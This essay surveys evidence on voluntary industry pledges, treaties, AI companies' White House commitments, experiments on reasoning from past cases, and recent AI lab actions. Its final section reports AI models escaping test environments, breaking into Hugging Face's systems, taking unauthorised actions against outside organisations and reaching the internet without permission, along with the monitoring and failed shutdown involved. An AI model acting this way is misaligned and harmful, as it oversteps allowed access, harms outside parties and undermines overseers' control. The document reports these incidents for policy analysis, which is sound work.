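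The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again correcting for self-selection, and found that members' safety improved. One possible reason is that an explosion costs the company itself a great deal, so managers have their own reasons to use good advice, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

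### Adding outside auditors

The trade association changed the programme after this criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of Responsible Care as saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 the association required every member to have outside auditors certify its management system.

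*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after this change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

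The results may have been disappointing because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. By then, American law also required much of what the programme had originally asked for, so members and non-members may have been doing similar things.

Outside audits of management systems have sometimes been associated with better results. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than plants without the certificate. So the Responsible Care studies show that adding auditors isn't always enough, but they don't show whether auditors with a different task would have helped.

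### Do treaties work?

Researchers have also measured the effects of many promises governments make to one another. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies. One of the team explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and that 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, had enough detail to combine statistically.

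The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policy-makers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

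Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Before doing the analysis, the team had planned to compare enforcement mechanisms, according to its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the comparison was not prompted by the results.

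But enforcement may not cause the better results, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Other researchers also put less weight on penalties. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary, cites research finding that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with "soft" international law.

The main criticism of the review is that it pools treaties with very different aims. An average of the effects of an arms treaty and a fisheries treaty describes neither, and it can hide a success such as the agreement that phased out CFCs.

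To combine such different outcomes, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty raises trade by an estimated 2 percent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, Z is 2. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error would halve and Z would be 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same. If the review used Z in this way, trade treaties might look more effective partly because governments record trade in detail, whereas human rights abuses are much harder to count.

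### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the 16 companies could show that they had kept these commitments.

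They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

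Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but their scores for individual companies imply 17 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

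Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. Every company also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The researchers also had to interpret vague promises, such as "protecting children". They gave Meta credit for that one because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

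The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before 2023 or compare them with companies that didn't sign. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without making commitments to the White House. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but the researchers suspect that the early signers already had practices that suited the commitments.

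### Choosing between a pledge, outside checks and a law

A lab that signs a voluntary pledge shouldn't expect the pledge alone to change how its rivals behave. Responsible Care's members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, even though the program had detailed codes and regular meetings where companies could embarrass poor performers. A pledge can still be useful for announcing something the lab has already decided to do. It would help if the pledge specified what evidence would show that the lab had kept it, as Wang and colleagues advise. They also suggest that companies publish a report on their actions six months after signing.

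Adding outside checks seems worthwhile if the auditors examine results and a bad result has consequences. An auditor who confirms that a lab has a security policy does much the same as Responsible Care's auditors did. An auditor who hires people to try to steal the model weights would learn more. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and point to the regulator that backed peer inspection of nuclear plants.

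The evidence for supporting a law is less direct, because none of these studies compares a law with a pledge on the same subject. The treaty review gives some reason to prefer a law with penalties to one that only requires companies to publish information. But a government can fine a company much more easily than countries can punish one another, so transparency rules might work better in national law than they have in treaties.

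A lab can make a pledge now and also lobby for a law. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. But politicians may see a pledge as a reason to wait. Some critics of Responsible Care cite the association's internal documents to argue that the program was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. A lab that wants a law could reduce this risk by saying in the pledge which parts it wants the government to make compulsory.

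### When an industry has only a few firms

These averages are a poor guide to an industry with only a few firms. Free riding is easier in a large industry, where each company can hope that nobody will notice its behaviour. In a small industry, a single company may care enough about the industry's reputation to contribute more than its share. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company large enough to gain from joining even if others made no effort. They also warn that Responsible Care is only one case, even though their data cover thousands of firms.

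Researchers could not easily repeat the chemical studies on leading AI labs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves nobody to compare them with. Even if some labs stayed out, there would be too few for a convincing test. Suppose three of six labs sign a pledge and those three then have the three best safety records. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so if the pledge had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this result would be

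1/20 = 5 percent.

Suppose three of six labs sign a commitment and turn out to be the three safest. If signing were random and had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 20. That is the clearest result possible with six labs, and it only just reaches the threshold that researchers commonly use for statistical significance. With two signers among four labs, the chance would be 1 in 6. Labs also don't sign at random, so the three signers might have been the safest even without signing.

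Results at AI labs are also hard to measure. Chemical plants report their toxic releases in pounds every year, but AI labs file no comparable reports on stolen models or failed safeguards. The worst accidents people fear from AI may be too rare to analyze statistically, so a study would probably have to track something more frequent, such as how often a lab releases a model before finishing the tests it promised.

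## Experiments and archives on how people use past cases

Stein-Perlman suggested that a list of past actions might illustrate options, build intuition and help people communicate. Researchers have tested similar claims on students, conflict specialists and members of the public, but not on people who work at AI labs. The results might be quite different for lab staff, because they know their own problems far better than a student knows how to treat a tumour, and they have more at stake in the answer.

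### Finding an option in a distant story

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

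Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. His solution has the same structure as the doctor's, although the story has nothing to do with medicine.

In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak split 143 students into three groups. One group read the fortress story, another read about a general who sends small groups down many roads to put on a parade for a dictator, and the third read no story. Gick and Holyoak told the students who read a story that it might help and let them look back at it. They asked all the students to write down every idea, even those they rejected.

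| | Fortress story | Parade story | No story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested rays from several directions | 76% | 49% | 8% |
| Gave the complete solution | 57% | 31% | 8% |
| Suggested protecting the tissue or making it less sensitive | 2% | 16% | 28% |
| Average number of other ideas | 1.17 | 1.40 | 2.12 |

The two generals do much the same thing, and other students rated their stories about equally good at suggesting the solution. The fortress story probably helped more because that general's problem resembled the doctor's. The fortress general and the doctor both had to overcome something without causing damage, while the parade general only had to impress his ruler. Someone who wants a lab to notice an option should therefore describe the past actor's goal and the obstacles to it, as well as what the actor did. The case record has a question about what triggered an action, but it could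 use a seventh question about the actor's problem.

### Readers often need a hint

The students in that experiment knew the story might help. Pedone (2001) summarises results with and without such a hint from experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983. About 10 percent of people solved the puzzle without a story. About 30 percent solved it after reading a story that nobody had told them to use. Roughly another 50 percent solved it once they got a hint, so about half the participants had already read a story that could help them solve the puzzle but hadn't thought of using it.

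Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly. People seem most likely to miss a useful past case when it comes from a distant field. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one problem as a guide to another. They do this much less often when the earlier problem comes from a different field and looks different on the surface, as most precedents for AI labs do.

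Katja Grace guessed that people mostly notice the actions they have seen others take. The experiments partly support her guess. A story tripled the share of people who found the solution, even without a hint, but people often missed the solution despite having seen the action in the story. A lab is therefore unlikely to get much from a hundred case histories on a shared drive unless each one names the option it suggests for a lab.

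Hints may matter less for a team than for one person reading alone. Suppose ten people try the puzzle independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of solving it without a story. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If all ten have read the story and each has a 30 percent chance, this rises to

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Colleagues tend to think alike, so a real team would gain less than this, and its members would still have to recognise the good idea when they heard it.

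A hint can also send people in the wrong direction. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, some people read a version of the story in which the general tunnels under the mines. The matching treatment is to cut a path to the tumour, but the puzzle rules out operating. Eight people suggested it anyway, four of them only after the experimenter prompted them to use the story. Most people who proposed operating seemed to doubt the idea. One reader worked out that the tunnel didn't help because mines lie near the surface, so soldiers can dig beneath them, but healthy tissue surrounds a tumour on every side.

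An adviser who tells a lab that a case is relevant gives the same kind of hint, and may be wrong. The adviser should say which feature makes the case relevant, so that the lab's staff can check whether the lab shares it.

Comparing two cases may reduce the need for hints. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner reported in 1999 that negotiators who compared two cases were more likely to apply the shared lesson in their own negotiation than those who read the cases separately. Comparison makes it easier to see what the cases have in common. For example, Breit's committee in 1940 and the software makers who repaired the internet's naming system in 2008 each shared a dangerous finding within a small group and planned to publish it later. A reader who knows only the first case may remember it as being about uranium, but comparing the two gives them a general idea that could also apply to a flaw in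 a language model.

### Examples can crowd out other ideas

The fortress story made students much better at finding one solution, but they averaged little more than half as many other ideas as students who read no story. Hardly any of those who read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue.

The story may have kept other ideas from coming to mind, or the students may have stopped once they had a good answer. They were told to write down as many solutions as possible, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely, but the experiment can't show which is right. Stopping early does little harm in a puzzle with a neat solution, but a lab's options all have drawbacks, and the second or third idea may be the one its board and lawyers will accept.

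Readers may also copy the faults of an example along with its merits. Jansson and Smith found in 1991 that designers who were shown an example copied its features, including its flaws, into their own designs. Blue and Hogan think the organisers of the Asilomar conference on AI made a similar mistake by repeating the narrow guest list of the 1975 meeting. A lab that models a pledge on IBM's promise about facial recognition could copy its undefined terms. A case history should therefore identify which parts of an arrangement worked badly, so that readers don't copy all of it.

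Readers seem to do better when a case history tells them what the past actor did than when they have to work out a solution themselves. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to suggest ways for the general to capture the fortress and then attempt the tumour puzzle. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 9 found the matching treatment, compared with 3 of the other 23, though the 22 may just have been better at puzzles. In total, only 12 of the 45 (27 percent) found the treatment, compared with 76 percent of students who read what the general did.

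### Forecasting with structured analogies

Someone with good intuition about past cases should be able to predict roughly how a new one will turn out. In Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts who relied on their own judgment correctly predicted 32 percent of decisions in real conflicts. A more disciplined use of past cases raised this to 46 percent. A working paper with the same title, by Green and Armstrong (2004), sets out the procedure:

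1. An administrator writes a short description of the conflict, preferably with a list of possible outcomes. The administrator should take advice from unbiased experts, or from experts whose biases oppose one another.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar situations as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
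4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, as on Neustadt and May's sheet, and rates each past case from 0 to 10 for similarity. The expert also picks the outcome on the administrator's list that is closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast, using a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

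In one completed questionnaire, for example, the conflict was a hostile bid by one telephone company for another. The expert thought of a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated them 8, 4 and 3. The outcome of the bank takeover matched a successful bid at about the original price, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about that price.

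Green and Armstrong recruited experts by email to make forecasts about eight conflicts, and disguised those that had already happened. They discarded eight responses from experts who recognised a conflict. The experts made 106 forecasts by unaided judgment and 97 with structured analogies.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
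| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Professional players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket distribution deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Water dispute between two countries | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts who could think of two or more past cases made correct forecasts 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of one. The figure was 60 percent for experts who had at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one.

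That last figure comes from only 23 forecasts. If they were independent, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 45 or 75 percent. Green and Armstrong acknowledge that eight conflicts is also a small sample.

A more serious weakness is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They considered this unnecessary because they wanted experts rather than a representative sample. Wanting experts is a good reason not to survey the general public, but it doesn't ensure that similar experts used each method. The structured method took more effort and fewer people agreed to use it, so those who did may have been more diligent. Green and Armstrong also put experts who tried the structured method but couldn't think of a past case in the unaided group. They found that these experts did slightly better than the rest of that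 group, so including them did not exaggerate the method's advantage.

General experience did not seem to help, as experts with at least five years in conflict management were slightly less accurate with the method than those with less. Experts were correct 49 percent of the time when they had direct experience of the past case, compared with 37 percent when they knew it only from others' accounts. For a lab wondering whether a regulator will accept its proposal, this suggests asking someone who took part in a similar negotiation, even if that person has never worked on AI.

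Having several cases to choose from may help because one of them is likely to be a close match. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all of an expert's cases, such as picking the most common outcome, and got 39 or 40 percent right. Following only the closest case got 46 percent right. People who can recall several cases may also know more about such conflicts, which could explain the benefit instead.

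In 22 instances, experts made final predictions that differed from the outcomes of the cases they had listed. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the administrator's rule would have been right 45 percent.

Like the students who had read about the fortress, an expert who worked with Daniel Kahneman didn't use the relevant cases he knew until somebody asked about them. Green and Armstrong retell Kahneman's story of their team, which was designing a school course for the Israeli education ministry. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert, who had long experience of such work, to think of similar projects. The expert recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

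Role play may predict decisions even better than past cases do. Green had 492 students act out the parties in eight conflicts, and 62 percent of the resulting 105 forecasts were right. In the same comparison, experts using structured analogies on their own got 45 percent right, and game theorists got about a third. A lab that wants to know how its rivals would respond to a pause could have some of its staff play them. Past cases would still help it find options to try out.

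### How past cases mislead

People who look for a past case on their own often stop at the first one that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, officials relied on the example of Milford Haven, a British oil port. Green and Armstrong report that the officials considered it the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to prove that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The spill doesn't prove that approving Eastport was a mistake, but it does show that a few good years at Milford Haven were weak evidence of safety.

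Officials often talk about past cases. Green and Armstrong cite one count in which analogies made up a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on the first American development aid programme. Yuen Foong Khong's archival study *Analogies at War* (1992) examined the 1965 decisions on the Vietnam War and the analogies that officials drew with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. According to Green and Armstrong, Khong concluded that officials based most of their early decisions in the war on forecasts from such analogies.

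Officials may choose a policy first and then look for history to support it. President Lyndon Johnson invoked Munich in public to argue against conciliation in Vietnam, but a politician might do that whatever his real reasons. Archives can partly show whether an analogy influenced a decision or only justified it. If an official raised the analogy in private while still undecided, it was probably more than a justification. But archives can't show what the same official would have decided without it.

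Experiments can show whether past cases affect people's decisions, because researchers can remind different people of different cases. Thomas Gilovich reported in 1981 that details that brought Munich or Vietnam to mind affected what people recommended in an invented crisis, even though the details had no bearing on it.

Later work found that the effect on predictions about real disputes was small. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had people read about one supposed cause of the Second World War, either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or its appeasement at Munich in 1938. They then read an invented newspaper article about Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States took either an uncompromising or a conciliatory position. They estimated how likely Iran was to use nuclear energy peacefully over the next five years or to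 pursue a weapon.

If people had applied the lesson they read, those who read about Versailles would have worried more about an uncompromising policy, and those who read about Munich more about a conciliatory one. Among 132 mostly Belgian students, expectations were about 12 points worse, on a scale from −100 to 100, when American policy repeated the mistake they had read about. In an exact replication with 392 British adults, the average difference was close to zero.

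Across all four of their experiments, which also covered military action against Islamic State and the Catalan referendum, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. Based on the spread of the British answers, that would be about 3 points on the same scale. Among people who knew relatively little about the current dispute, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 9 points. Ghilani and her colleagues suggest that people who know more already have settled views and don't need to rely on a single example. An AI lab's engineers may therefore be harder to mislead with a bad precedent about AI than with one about a subject they know less well, such as export law.

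### Whether a precedent persuades people

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports that most earlier experiments found that analogies had little or no effect on public opinion. One earlier study in Chile compared police brutality with repression under the Pinochet regime. The comparison increased support for police reform only among people who already leaned that way, such as those on the left.

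Blair and colleagues found a clearer effect in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a foreign policy problem and a president's response. For some participants, chosen at random, the president justified the response with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to think the president had chosen the best strategy, compared with no analogy.

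The researchers also compared analogies with other reasons a president might give. An analogy persuaded people more than an appeal to gut feeling, but no more than other reasoned arguments, such as the advice of experts. So a lab that already has a good argument for a proposal may gain little by replacing it with a historical comparison.

These results concern agreement, so they don't show whether a precedent helps people understand a proposal. Blair and colleagues warn that politicians who draw the wrong lesson from history could use analogies to win support for unwise policies.

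### Testing historical examples on a language model

Historical examples might also help AI systems that analyse policy. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, preprint, September 2026), a language model sorted failures of governance into seven types. These include "foreign free-riding", in which the decisive actor works outside the country that made the rule, and "governance lag", in which institutions respond too slowly. When the researchers gave the model historical examples from outside AI, its accuracy on new cases rose from 0.75 to 0.83. They call this direct evidence that the same kinds of failure recur in different fields.

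The result is too weak to rely on. It appears in an appendix about an older system, and Le and colleagues say they do not claim that system's results as findings of the new paper. They report the two figures without saying there how many new cases the model sorted. Both figures would fit a total of 12 cases, with 9 sorted correctly before and 10 after, so the whole improvement could be one case.

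The labels are a bigger problem, because accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' own sorting of 57 cases, and the researchers describe their labels as hypotheses. In one place they write that people wrote every entry by hand and that no model generated the data, but elsewhere they write that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, coded the causal chains that the labels belong to. If a model did help with the labels, a similar model might agree with them for reasons unrelated to history.

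A language model sorted all 57 cases without seeing the labels, and its choices matched the labels in 56 percent of cases. The researchers also report a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.32. The two figures are inconsistent, because a 56 percent match across categories of these sizes implies a kappa of at least 0.45. The researchers also compared their own view of which control had failed with the findings of eight official inquiries, and agreed with only four.

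Even with perfect labels, the historical examples might have helped just by showing the model how the researchers use their categories. A fairer test would give one model historical examples and another the same number of AI examples, then score both against labels from people outside the project.

### Running a session at a lab

If a lab wants its rivals to delay releasing models that are good at finding flaws in software, its policy team could begin by having each person write down options alone, before anyone mentions a precedent. None of these studies tested that order, but it makes sense if examples keep people from thinking of other ideas. Working alone at first probably does little harm, because Green and Armstrong found that experts who consulted colleagues were no better at forecasting than those who did not.

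The team would then read several cases, including failures, each with a note on the option it suggests. Two useful cases are physicists' 1939 plan to withhold papers on fission and the joint repair of the internet's domain name system. The team should compare these two directly and try to write one sentence that is true of both. They might write that withholding information works only while everyone who could release it agrees not to.

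Next, they would list the differences and say why each one matters. The software makers lost no sales by waiting, but the French physicists feared losing research money and refused to join. The lab's rivals would lose sales, so they resemble the physicists on this point. Anyone who prefers the more hopeful precedent should have to say what new evidence would make the analogy implausible, a question The Strategist recommends. A good answer might be a rival's private estimate that it would lose major customers from a delay.

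To make a forecast, each person would rate how similar the past cases are to the current one and write down the outcome of the closest case before hearing anyone else's view. Some staff could then play the rivals and see whether they accept the offer.

A large lab could also test whether reading cases helps its own people. It could give case histories to a random half of its volunteers and ask everyone to list options for the same problem. Outsiders who didn't know who had read the cases would then judge the lists. If reading cases raised the share of people who found a particular good option from 10 to 30 percent, as in the tumour experiments without a hint, the lab would need about 62 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

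## What AI companies have done so far

AI companies have made safety promises and later dropped some of them, withheld finished models, interrupted their own training and taken the US government to court. These are closer precedents for a lab than anything physicists or chemical companies did, because the companies faced the same rivals and sold the same technology. But the record is short, and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

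### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. It worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

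OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise required no immediate action, and the company has never acted on it. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close to success and cared enough about safety. Leaders who have spent years competing with another company are unlikely to conclude that it deserves to win. A lab that wanted to copy the clause could make it more credible by naming outsiders to decide when the conditions had been met.

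OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, still cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published a new statement of principles, which Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found did not mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI did write that it expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The 2018 charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

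### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense use AI to identify objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. The press reported on the work in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

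Six days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The contract was reportedly worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that some executives had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. The department continued Project Maven with other contractors after Google withdrew.

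In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google deleted the list of uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law.

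OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some military use in 2024, so if Google had kept its pledge, it would have been giving up work that its rivals now accepted. Google's employees also seemed to have less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 workers over protests against a contract with the Israeli government. A lab's pledge may depend on its staff being able to force the company to keep it, and they may not always have that power.

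### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that outsiders couldn't check its claims without the model. Others thought it sensible to practise withholding models before a really dangerous one came along. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it. OpenAI's caution therefore kept outsiders from downloading a model of that size for at most six months. That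 may have been long enough, since the company wanted time to watch what people did with the smaller versions.

Withholding a model is more effective when few others can build it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Two graduate students could not have copied Mythos, although a large competitor might have built something similar within months.

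### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, and set precautions for each level. Anthropic would pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could put the precautions in place.

Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks from its models.

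Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had also come to think that some of the old requirements distorted its safety work. It had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many readers had taken the policy as a firm promise to stop even if no one else did.

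Critics replied that a promise to pause mattered precisely when companies were competing. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down without giving up much, so it hardly needs a promise. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told TIME that he liked the plan for public risk reports but feared that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

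Both sides have a point. If stopping alone just lets a less careful company take the lead, keeping such a promise could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic knew about this problem in 2023, when it already had strong competitors, and the promise had earned it some trust. Other people now have reason to put less trust in any lab's promise to do something expensive later.

### Partial pauses in training

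Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily paused some of their training. They did so within six months of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covering the new policy in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

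OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The company used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted that run on 28 August.

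OpenAI also had reason to slow work on Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, the highest on its scale. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing work on Astra and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

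In this case, OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance, and it acted on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof. That is better evidence that such rules can affect a lab's behaviour than published frameworks alone. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, with oversight from a board committee. The company also began rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

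OpenAI wrote of the pause's "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. A lab that follows this example would need a similar share of extra computing for as long as the monitoring lasts.

Anthropic revealed its own pause on 31 August. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions against outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' cyber skills, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but that some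 high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo pointed out that the company gave no date for resuming the outside tests. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, judged that the pause in training was probably the expensive part but seemed smaller than OpenAI's.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the internet without permission. OpenAI had added monitoring in August, and Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen.

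This pause lasted 11 days and was broader than the one in the summer, since it covered training as well as internal use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after AI agents had tried to break out of its research systems and the company had fixed the flaws they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's new rule to train its most advanced models "with no internet access" until it has adequate safeguards.

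| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The break-in at Hugging Face and concern about Astra | Three incidents during tests | A model's unauthorised use of the internet |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run; some internal use | Outside cyber tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Training and internal use of the most capable models with tools |
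| **How long** | Two weeks for most of the training; longer for the largest run and some work on Astra | Several weeks for most of the training | 11 days |
| **What restarted** | The largest run, on 28 August | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August | Training on 1 October, without internet access |

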